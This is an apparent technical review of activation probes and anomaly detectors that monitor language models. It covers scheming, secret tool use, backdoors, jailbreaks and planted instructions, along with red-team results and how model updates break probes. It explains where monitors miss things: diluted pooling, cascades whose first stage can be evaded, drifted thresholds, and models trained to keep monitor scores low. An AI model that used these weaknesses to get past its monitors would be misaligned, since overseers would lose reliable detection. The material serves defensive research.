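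On the bottom three test sets, no method reached 20% on any of the six models tested. The best result was 14.7% on secret tool use, from a language model that graded conversations against written rules. The perplexity detector averages over all tokens, so it dilutes the signal just as mean pooling does. Flattery affects the wording of a whole reply, but a false report about a playlist has only a few tokens out of place. An ensemble of five guard models didn't help either, because their scores were nearly the same.

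Feng and colleagues also tested the monitors on 500 harmless conversations in Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none, but combined with the Mahalanobis detector it flagged 98.4%, a larger share than in any of the harmful test sets. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

A rough calculation helps explain why so few examples made such a difference. Suppose a share p of the normal data lies a distance d from the rest in some direction. These examples add about p·d² to the variance in that direction, so the detector counts the shift as at most

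d / √(p·d²) = 1/√p

standard deviations, however large d is. If there were 40,000 normal conversations, 20 more in Swahili would cap the shift at about 45, and typical total distances in this benchmark are between 50 and 100. The drawback is that the detector also becomes more tolerant of harmful conversations in Swahili. And a developer has to find each kind of harmless anomaly before adding examples of it, usually by reviewing false alarms.

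### How large the average gain is

Feng and colleagues describe the gain as a rise from 39% to 45%, as 7 percentage points, and as 4 to 7 points, all for Gemma-2-9B. Adding only the perplexity detector gained 4.3 points, adding only the Mahalanobis detector gained 6.0, and adding both gained 6.9. The full results vary more than these figures.

| Model | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors | Gain from both |
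|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% | 5.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% | 7.5 |

Gemma-2-27B is the exception. Feng and colleagues suspect it was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every model size. With both detectors, its recall also barely changed on any test set, which suggests that the rule for choosing λ gave the detectors very little weight.

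These averages include the familiar kinds of harm, where there was little room for improvement. On the seven new failures alone, the guard model averaged 31.3% for Gemma-2-9B, and adding both detectors raised this by 7.9 points to 39.2%. The gain was smaller at a stricter threshold of 0.5% FPR, where the guard model averaged 33.7% and no combination with these detectors exceeded 36.0%.

The comparison with a guard model 20 times larger comes from the Qwen models. The 1.5B model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of the 32B guard model alone. The smaller monitor's largest lead was on scheming, with 43.3% against 24.8%, but its guard model alone caught 35.8%. The larger guard model was better at catching controlling advice and familiar kinds of harm. Among the Gemma models, the smallest one with both detectors got 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the largest guard model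 alone. The results therefore don't show that adding anomaly detection generally helps as much as making the guard model 20 times larger.

### Measuring the change from layer to layer

A Mahalanobis detector on a single layer can miss an anomaly that shows up elsewhere in the model. The layerwise convergence fingerprints of Min and colleagues cover every layer. They start from the change between neighbouring layers at the last token of the prompt:

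δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

where hₗ is the activation after layer l. The method subtracts the average change on normal examples, μₗ, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σₗ, and takes the length of the result:

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖

It then puts the scores of all layers on a common scale, as a list z, and combines them with a second Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

z̄ is the average list for normal examples, and P is the inverse of their estimated covariance matrix. For a model with 32 layers, the covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries, so 200 normal examples can be enough to estimate it. The system declines to answer if D is above a threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate.

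Min and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Only one test used models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Across 14 backdoors per model, the method let through an average of 0.7% of triggered prompts on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama-3-8B. A version that read only one late layer let through 14.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, because several backdoors showed up mainly in earlier layers.

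| Input | Share flagged, by model | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that assign the model an unrestricted role | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with milder role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 27–92% | 13–22% |
| Instructions planted in an email or a question about code | 100% | 13–19% |
| Malicious code planted in an email | 100% | 13–19% |
| Malicious code planted in a question about code | 43–100% | 13–19% |

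The last two rows show that detection depends on what is normal in a given setting. The detector always flagged code in an email, where it is out of place, but the detector for Llama missed more than half of the malicious additions among questions about code. What counts as normal also depends on the calibration examples, and Min and colleagues found that calibrating on a general set of instructions didn't work for email or code. The results for harmful requests without a jailbreak are harder to interpret because there were no harmless requests on the same subjects for comparison, so we can't tell whether the detector reacted to the harm or to an unfamiliar topic.

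The false alarm rates are the main obstacle to using this method alone. They also prevent a direct comparison with the recall figures of Feng and colleagues, who allowed a false alarm rate of 1%. Supervised detectors did better in Min and colleagues' comparison on jailbreaks. One that had labelled examples of each attack had an AUROC 0.16 higher on average for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.03 higher for Qwen2.5-14B. It needed 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt.

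### When an anomaly detector adds to a supervised monitor

To explain their results, Feng and colleagues examined the activations of the guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations mostly lay along a single line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling advice lay along the same line, where the guard model's score already contains most of the information that Mahalanobis distance could add, and the Mahalanobis detector raised recall by only about 6 points on each. Insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools lay far from the line. A monitor that mainly measures position along the line is unlikely to catch them, and the guard model caught less than 1% of each.

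Using distance from normal data improved recall most, in relative terms, on the three test sets of failures far from the safe–unsafe axis, where it should help most. Recall on these sets still reached only 0.4% to 3.6%. In percentage points, the largest gains were on jailbreaks, from 32% to 54%, and on scheming, from 25% to 43%.

Adding the scores may be partly responsible, because a guard model that confidently classifies a conversation as safe can cancel out a large distance. This could easily happen with tool calls, since they always succeeded in the training data and were labeled "safe". A separate alarm for large distances would avoid the problem, but it would use up part of the permitted false alarms, and it wouldn't help if the distances were too small. On Gemma-2-9B, the same sum was high enough to flag nearly all harmless Swahili conversations but fewer than 10% of conversations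 with secret tool use.

The detector also depended on supervised training. It needed no examples of the seven new failures, but it worked well only on activations from a model trained on labelled examples of other harms. With last-token activations from the original Gemma-2-9B, before its training as a guard model, average recall was 39.4%, hardly better than the guard model alone. With activations from the trained guard model, it was 44.8%.

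More varied training data can help more than an anomaly detector. When Feng and colleagues also trained the Gemma-2-9B guard model on the other six failures, it caught 82% of scheming and 41% of secret tool use without a detector. Some of this probably came from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve tools. With the extra training, the model caught 61% of jailbreaks, less than the 70% caught with both detectors, and only 2% of insecure code.

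An anomaly detector that measures distance from normal activations can't detect a failure that leaves activations within their normal range, though a supervised probe trained on labelled examples may still detect it. This limit also explains the worst results of Min and colleagues. One backdoored version each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B also misbehaved on clean prompts, so the activations for triggered and clean prompts nearly overlapped, and the detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Min and colleagues exclude these two models from their main averages, which lowers the shares missed to 4.2% and 1.3%. A developer who downloads such a model and calibrates the detector on it would treat its misbehaviour as normal.

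## Probes in production systems tested by red teams

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use dense probes to guard commercial chatbots and have published detailed tests of them. The harmless test data include real user traffic, and Anthropic paid attackers to try to break its finished system. The tests cover only dense probes, not SAE monitors or anomaly detectors.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

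Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because security staff ask legitimate questions that closely resemble them. The probes use activations from halfway through the model and cover only the prompt, not the answer.

The training set is small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 conversations that gradually become malicious. Kramár and colleagues also trained on harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened, but they don't count these separately. They left out long prompts because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory.

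The validation set has only short prompts, some ordinary and some attacks. Kramár and colleagues used it to choose the best of 100 random starts for each design and to set the threshold. The test set is much broader. Its harmless part includes 33,132 ordinary short prompts, 812 ordinary long prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens, and security questions and conversations. Its harmful part includes short, long and multi-turn attacks, about 17,000 prompts made with published jailbreak methods, and an "automated red-teaming" set of 431 attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised.

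To set the threshold, they minimized a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary prompts get the largest weight because these prompts make up nearly all traffic, while an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable.

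The table shows four of the probes, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same texts.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
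| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention in a rolling window | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Kramár and colleagues train both linear designs in the same way, and the two differ only in how they pool the token scores afterwards. Replacing the mean with a moving average removed most of the misses in all three columns, but it also raised false alarms from 8% to 75% on harmless security conversations and from 0.5% to nearly 14% on ordinary long prompts. The rows therefore have different FPRs, and part of the improvement comes from flagging more inputs.

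On ordinary short prompts, however, the kind of harmless text that Kramár and colleagues used to set the threshold, the two linear probes have almost the same false positive rate (FPR). A threshold that gives two monitors the same FPR on one kind of harmless text can give them very different rates on another. The 75% figure is also imprecise, because the set of security conversations is probably small. Every rate reported for it is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that it contains just 61 conversations, of which the moving-average probe flagged 46.

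Kramár and colleagues also report results for a lower weight on misses, which leads to higher thresholds for flagging a prompt. At its higher threshold, the moving-average linear probe flagged only 0.35% of ordinary short prompts and missed 27% of the automated red-teaming prompts. Both figures are better than those of the rolling-window attention probe in the table. But the linear probe still flagged 4% of ordinary long prompts and 67% of harmless security conversations, so raising the threshold doesn't solve its main problem, which is that it often mistakes conversations about security for attacks.

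The ranking of the two linear probes also depends on the weight given to misses. Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 6.18% for the mean probe and 8.63% for the moving-average probe. These figures match their published error rates only if each miss rate has a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the weighted errors would be 12.3% and 8.5%, and the moving-average probe would be better.

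The attention probe struggled mainly with long inputs. It caught nearly all known jailbreaks but missed 88% of long attacks, as expected from how pooling weights a short passage in a very long text. Kramár and colleagues describe this design as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but it had none at the threshold they chose. Restricting the attention weights to a rolling window reduced the misses on long attacks to 3%, with a modest increase in false alarms.

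The ordinary attention probe also worked when trained on long prompts, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but this training cost 22 times as much. A better pooling rule can thus make this training unnecessary when the prompts seen in use differ from the training prompts only in length.

Neither remedy helped much against disguised attacks. The rolling-window probe still missed 42% of the automated red-teaming set, and training on long prompts only lowered that to 36%. The rolling-window probe also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which were rare in the training set.

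### How far to trust the comparison

The choice of design mattered much more than the random start. Picking the best of 100 starts on the validation set lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 points for the median design. The gap between the best design and the mean-pooled linear probe was 3.9 points. Some starts would have done much better on the test set than the one Kramár and colleagues chose, but they couldn't have identified those starts from the validation set.

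They then resampled their results to see how often one design would beat another. The rolling-window attention probe beat both linear probes in every resample. Its results were indistinguishable from those of a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, and also found pooling rules based on the maximum.

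Training settings tuned for larger probes may have held back the linear probes for Gemini. When Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on 12 public datasets with Gemma-2-9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression, as run by Kantamneni and colleagues, reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's lower score to these same settings. Still, the mean-pooled probe for Gemini missed long attacks mainly because of its pooling, since a moving-average probe trained in the same way caught nearly all of them.

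These prompts include automated red-teaming but don't test an adaptive attacker, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each disguised prompt in a single attempt, without feedback from the monitor. In an earlier version of the test, the attacking model had ten turns and was told after each one whether it had been caught. It did no better than ten independent first attempts would have, so Kramár and colleagues dropped the extra turns.

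Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Their study helped Google put probes into the version of Gemini that customers use, but they report no results for the deployed system under attack.

### Cascades of probes and language models

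A company doesn't have to rely on a probe alone. In a cascade, the probe checks every text and a language model checks only the ones that the probe finds suspicious. If the probe costs C₁ per text, the language model costs C₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of texts, the average cost is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the chatbot, and the second monitor costs as much as the chatbot. If the probe sends 5% of texts to the second monitor, the cascade adds 5.1% to the cost of the service, compared with 100% for running the second monitor on every text.

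Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compared several first-stage monitors for detecting requests about biological weapons. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on 6,500 harmful prompts, including some from red-teamers who had attacked other models. A linear probe with a moving average performed between two separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The same kind of probe with mean pooling did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model.

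They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It worked about as well as a separate model that used a quarter of the guarded model's compute, and retraining more layers did not clearly improve it. A cascade with either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as its first stage performed nearly as well as the large classifier alone and used less than a tenth of the compute. When the added compute had to stay below 5%, the probe was the better choice.

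A cascade sometimes did slightly better than the larger model in its second stage did alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes. A harmless text causes a false alarm only if both stages flag it, and the probe filters out many harmless texts that the larger model would have flagged.

The weakness is that a harmful text can also escape by getting past only the first stage. Suppose a probe sends 99% of the harmful texts in a fixed test to the second stage, which catches 98% of those, so the cascade catches about 97% overall. If an attacker learns to write harmful prompts that the probe misses half the time, the cascade catches at most 50% of them, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could make a cascade less robust than its results on fixed test data suggest.

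The cascade for Gemini uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts texts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of the prompts to Flash. These advantages are uncertain because the error bars of most of the cascades overlap, and Kramár and colleagues picked the best thresholds by trying them on the test data.

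They also considered choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which can make better use of a fixed budget. They advise against this for a defence, because an attacker could resend a prompt until the random choice let it through.

### Anthropic's all-layer probe

Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a linear probe to this defence in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe checks for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Gemini probes, it also checks the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

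The probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list and scores each token with a weighted sum of that list. This still takes little compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge exchanges that aren't finished. Many harmful exchanges begin with harmless text. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that text a high score too, because it belongs to an exchange labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with two changes. First, they average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

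z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Then they weight the error at each position by how harmful the probe thinks the text is at that point:

loss = Σₜ aₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the usual classification error, which is large when the score indicates the wrong label with high confidence.

If a harmful exchange has 100 positions with an average score of −3, followed by 20 with an average score of +3, the last 20 get about 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore keep scoring the opening as harmless with almost no training penalty. If a harmless exchange has 100 positions at −3 and one at +3, the high-scoring position gets 80% of the weight, and training strongly penalizes it. This weighting suits a monitor that runs during an answer, because one high score is enough to interrupt a harmless conversation.

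Averaging the probe's scores over a 16-token window keeps a single stray token from causing an alarm. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because the system then has to store only one number.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, none of whom had contributed to the training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one three times larger, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

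Attacks succeeded more often without the averaging, without the weighted loss, or with fewer layers. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

The 1.4% is not comparable with the 42% of automated red-teaming prompts that the Gemini probe missed, because the two probes detect different subjects and only Anthropic's is applied to the answer. The harmless data also differ. WildChat consists mostly of everyday conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

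The 1.4% may also be too low, as they acknowledge. They judged whether the complete answer was harmful, but counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the model had already given the dangerous information. And the attacks were fixed, so nobody had adapted them to this probe.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

The same test showed that the probe is useful even next to a classifier that is slightly better. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of two monitors:

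z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

The probe combined with the larger separate classifier had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either monitor alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped much less, although it cost more.

They explain this by comparing how the monitors ranked the attacks. The rankings of the probe and the larger classifier were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, so the probe made more independent errors. If a classifier gives an attack a score of −1 and the probe gives it +3, the average is +1 and the system can still catch it, but averaging doesn't help if both monitors give it −1.

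Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight α for each pair on the test set, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the combination of the probe and the larger classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well. A bigger uncertainty is whether their errors would stay independent against an adaptive attacker, who looks specifically for prompts that fool both.

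### Red-teaming the deployed system

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial on live traffic that didn't affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

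Anthropic then offered red-teamers rewards of up to $35,000 for breaking the system with a single strategy that got useful answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as a strategy that works on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The red-teamers could change their approach whenever the system stopped them, which makes them black-box adaptive attackers.

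The red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that succeeded on all eight questions. The table compares these results with those for three earlier systems that had no probe.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
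| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The system with a probe has the lowest vulnerability rate, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, red teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. They would have about a 48% chance of finding at most one, assuming attempts are independent. At the oldest system's vulnerability rate, the chance would still be about 12%. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

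The system with a probe costs about an eighth as much as the cascade of two classifiers, and the red-teaming gave no sign that it was weaker.

The red-teaming results are for a system with three defences: the model's own training to refuse, the probe and the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues didn't red-team the deployed system with the probe or the classifier removed, and they don't report which defence failed in the one successful attack. The 1.4% figure is for the probe alone, but it comes from fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones.

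The second result is partly evidence about the probe, because the classifier runs on an exchange only if the probe's score reaches the threshold. Red-teamers who could reliably keep that score low would only have had to overcome the model's own refusals. They found so little, which suggests the probe was hard to avoid, at least at a threshold low enough to send 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Its recall would be lower at the much higher threshold it would need to refuse requests on its own.

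Whether red-teaming finds a vulnerability also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the reward programme found a strategy that broke the cascade of two classifiers on all eight questions at this level of detail, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Later deployments

OpenAI has since adopted probes as well, adding activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, when one of these first-stage classifiers detects a likely problem, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to continue. Anthropic also uses probes against hacking. *Section 3*, a summary of part of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes probes that monitor three categories of use.

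OpenAI's published results cover its safeguards as a whole and don't isolate the probes. Its safeguards against cyber misuse of Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledges that they cause more friction for harmless users. Either better detection or a lower alarm threshold could produce that result. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which tested all the safeguards together. The clearest improvement in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is in the model itself. Astra, the successor to Sol, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

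OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to monitor its own models for misbehaviour, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For models at least as capable as Sol, the classifiers run at every token generated during reinforcement learning and during evaluations with tools. When they flag a possible problem, increasingly compute-intensive automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning. The whole system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI gives no error rates for the classifiers.

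When a monitor checks an agent repeatedly during a long task, false alarms add up as they do over the tokens of a long text. Ten independent checks with a 5% FPR each have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore recommends setting the threshold on whole tasks. To be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For an FPR of 0.1%, the developer needs at least 2,995.

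Even then, the threshold may not work as intended on new tasks. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions in a tool's output, and counted a task as flagged if any of ten attempts raised an alarm. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it flagged none of the 38 tasks where the agent followed the instructions at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful tasks and treats the result as inconclusive, but the false alarm rates show the same problem as in the Gemini study.

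Monitors can fail for reasons unrelated to how well they classify text. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around their classifiers could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked. A monitor may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the coverage of Anthropic's blocking classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026.

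## What fine-tuning the monitored model does to its monitors

Developers keep changing their models after training the monitors. If the developer fine-tuned the model for an unrelated reason, any harm to the monitor is accidental. But if the monitor's score influenced the training, the model may have learned to keep that score low.

### Routine updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the accidental effect in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests and personal data, and to distinguish requests a model should refuse from safe ones that only look dangerous. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes.

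Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains only a small add-on called an adapter. Three of these updates added adapters trained for following general instructions, behaving safely or removing personal data from text. Three more merged the same adapters into the models' weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantized model.

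Every combination of model, task, update, layer and random training sample counts as one cell, and Duan completed 2,520 of them.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
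| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization is meant to preserve what the model does, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The contrast is clear, but the evidence is narrower than the 1,680 fine-tuned cells suggest, because they all come from eight training runs. The two LoRA rows are also nearly the same measurement, since merging an adapter barely changes the model. QLoRA's higher rate may also be partly due to its safety data, as the LoRA rows average over three kinds of data.

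The share of cells with a large drop varied widely by task: 57.1% for personal data, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes requests and 7.9% for refusal. These shares include the quantized models, where only 16 of 840 cells had a large drop. For fine-tuned models alone, the share must be between 82% and 86% for personal data and at most 12% for refusal.

Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow feature that fine-tuning can easily displace, and some of the adapters were also trained to handle such data differently. But safety training left the refusal probes fairly stable, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it.

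AUROC understates some of the damage. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 AUROC but nearly 12 percentage points of recall at a 1% FPR. The recall figure is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% FPR allows only one or two false alarms.

### Whether the signal has moved or disappeared

A drop in AUROC can mean that the model now represents harmfulness in a different direction or less clearly. If harmful activations are centred on (2, 0) and harmless ones on (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, a probe that reads the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.998.

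Fine-tuning might rotate all activations by 60°, which moves the centres to (1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). They are then 2 apart along the first coordinate, and the frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.92. Fine-tuning might instead move the centres to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) without any rotation, which also lowers the AUROC to 0.92. A new probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) restores the AUROC to 0.998 after the rotation, but no linear probe can exceed 0.92 in the second case because the signal is weaker.

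Retraining the probe therefore shows whether the signal has moved or been lost. In 42 cells, Duan's retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so the signal had mostly moved.

Retraining requires labelled examples, but a developer can often correct for drift without them. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores the converted activation:

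s(x) = w·(Ax) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + b

The right-hand side shows that realignment derives a new linear probe from the old one, so it can't recover a signal that no linear probe could find in the updated model.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The criterion for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70. Typically, though, probes for personal data reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and probes for harmful requests reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the method depends on matching each activation with its earlier version.

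Rotation doesn't always harm a linear probe, since movement at right angles to the probe's weights doesn't change its output. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models still worked on distilled versions, which were trained on another model's outputs.

Not every loss is due to drift. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested a probe for information given in the prompt as a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. This wasn't a safety probe, but the result is a reason not to assume that Duan's figures for small adapters hold for longer training.

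### When only the threshold is wrong

An update can also make a monitor's threshold unsuitable without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the AUROC stays the same because the texts are still ranked in the same order, but the false positive rate at the same threshold rises to 15%.

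Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost exactly this in a real model. They set the thresholds of linear probes for harmful prompts to give a 1% FPR and kept them fixed across 16 public model updates. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911.

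Some updates were tested on two datasets, giving 18 comparisons in total. False alarms at least doubled in ten of them. They fell by at least half in one, the update of Mistral's instruction-tuned model from version 0.1 to 0.2, which cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their previous rate but also cut recall from 74% to 37%. This failure is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms, because a developer is less likely to investigate a monitor that raises fewer alarms.

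No AUROC in these comparisons changed by more than 0.006, whereas Duan found large drops in over a third of cells for harmful requests. The choice of layer explains little of the difference. Shire and Kim tested 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in their first group of updates, and only two met Duan's criteria for a large drop or an unusable probe.

Differences between the probes may explain more. Shire and Kim averaged activations over many tokens and trained on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used only the last token and fewer than 600 prompts. Using more tokens also made probes more robust to typing errors in tests by David and colleagues. But nobody has compared the two designs on the same updates, and the updates differed between the two studies.

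A developer can fix a wrong threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold from their new scores. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, this brought the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

Realignment alone was not enough. With one way of fitting the matrix, the FPR was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases in each of three groups of updates. Duan had concluded that realigned probes needed no recalibration, but judged the repairs by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A developer who realigns or retrains a probe should also reset its threshold.

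Shire and Kim also tested a quick check for whether an update has done damage. It estimates the false positive rate from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the stored harmless prompts' scores:

estimated FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

T is the old threshold, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The check raises an alarm if the update at least doubles or halves this estimate. Across layers, it detected 92% of the harmful changes in FPR and correctly passed 90% of the other cases. A check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the harmful changes.

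### Sparse autoencoders and anomaly detectors after an update

In an SAE monitor, both the SAE and the classifier on top of it can become outdated, because both depend on the model's activations before fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites earlier work that used SAEs from a base model on its chat version and notes that tools built on base models often keep working, with exceptions.

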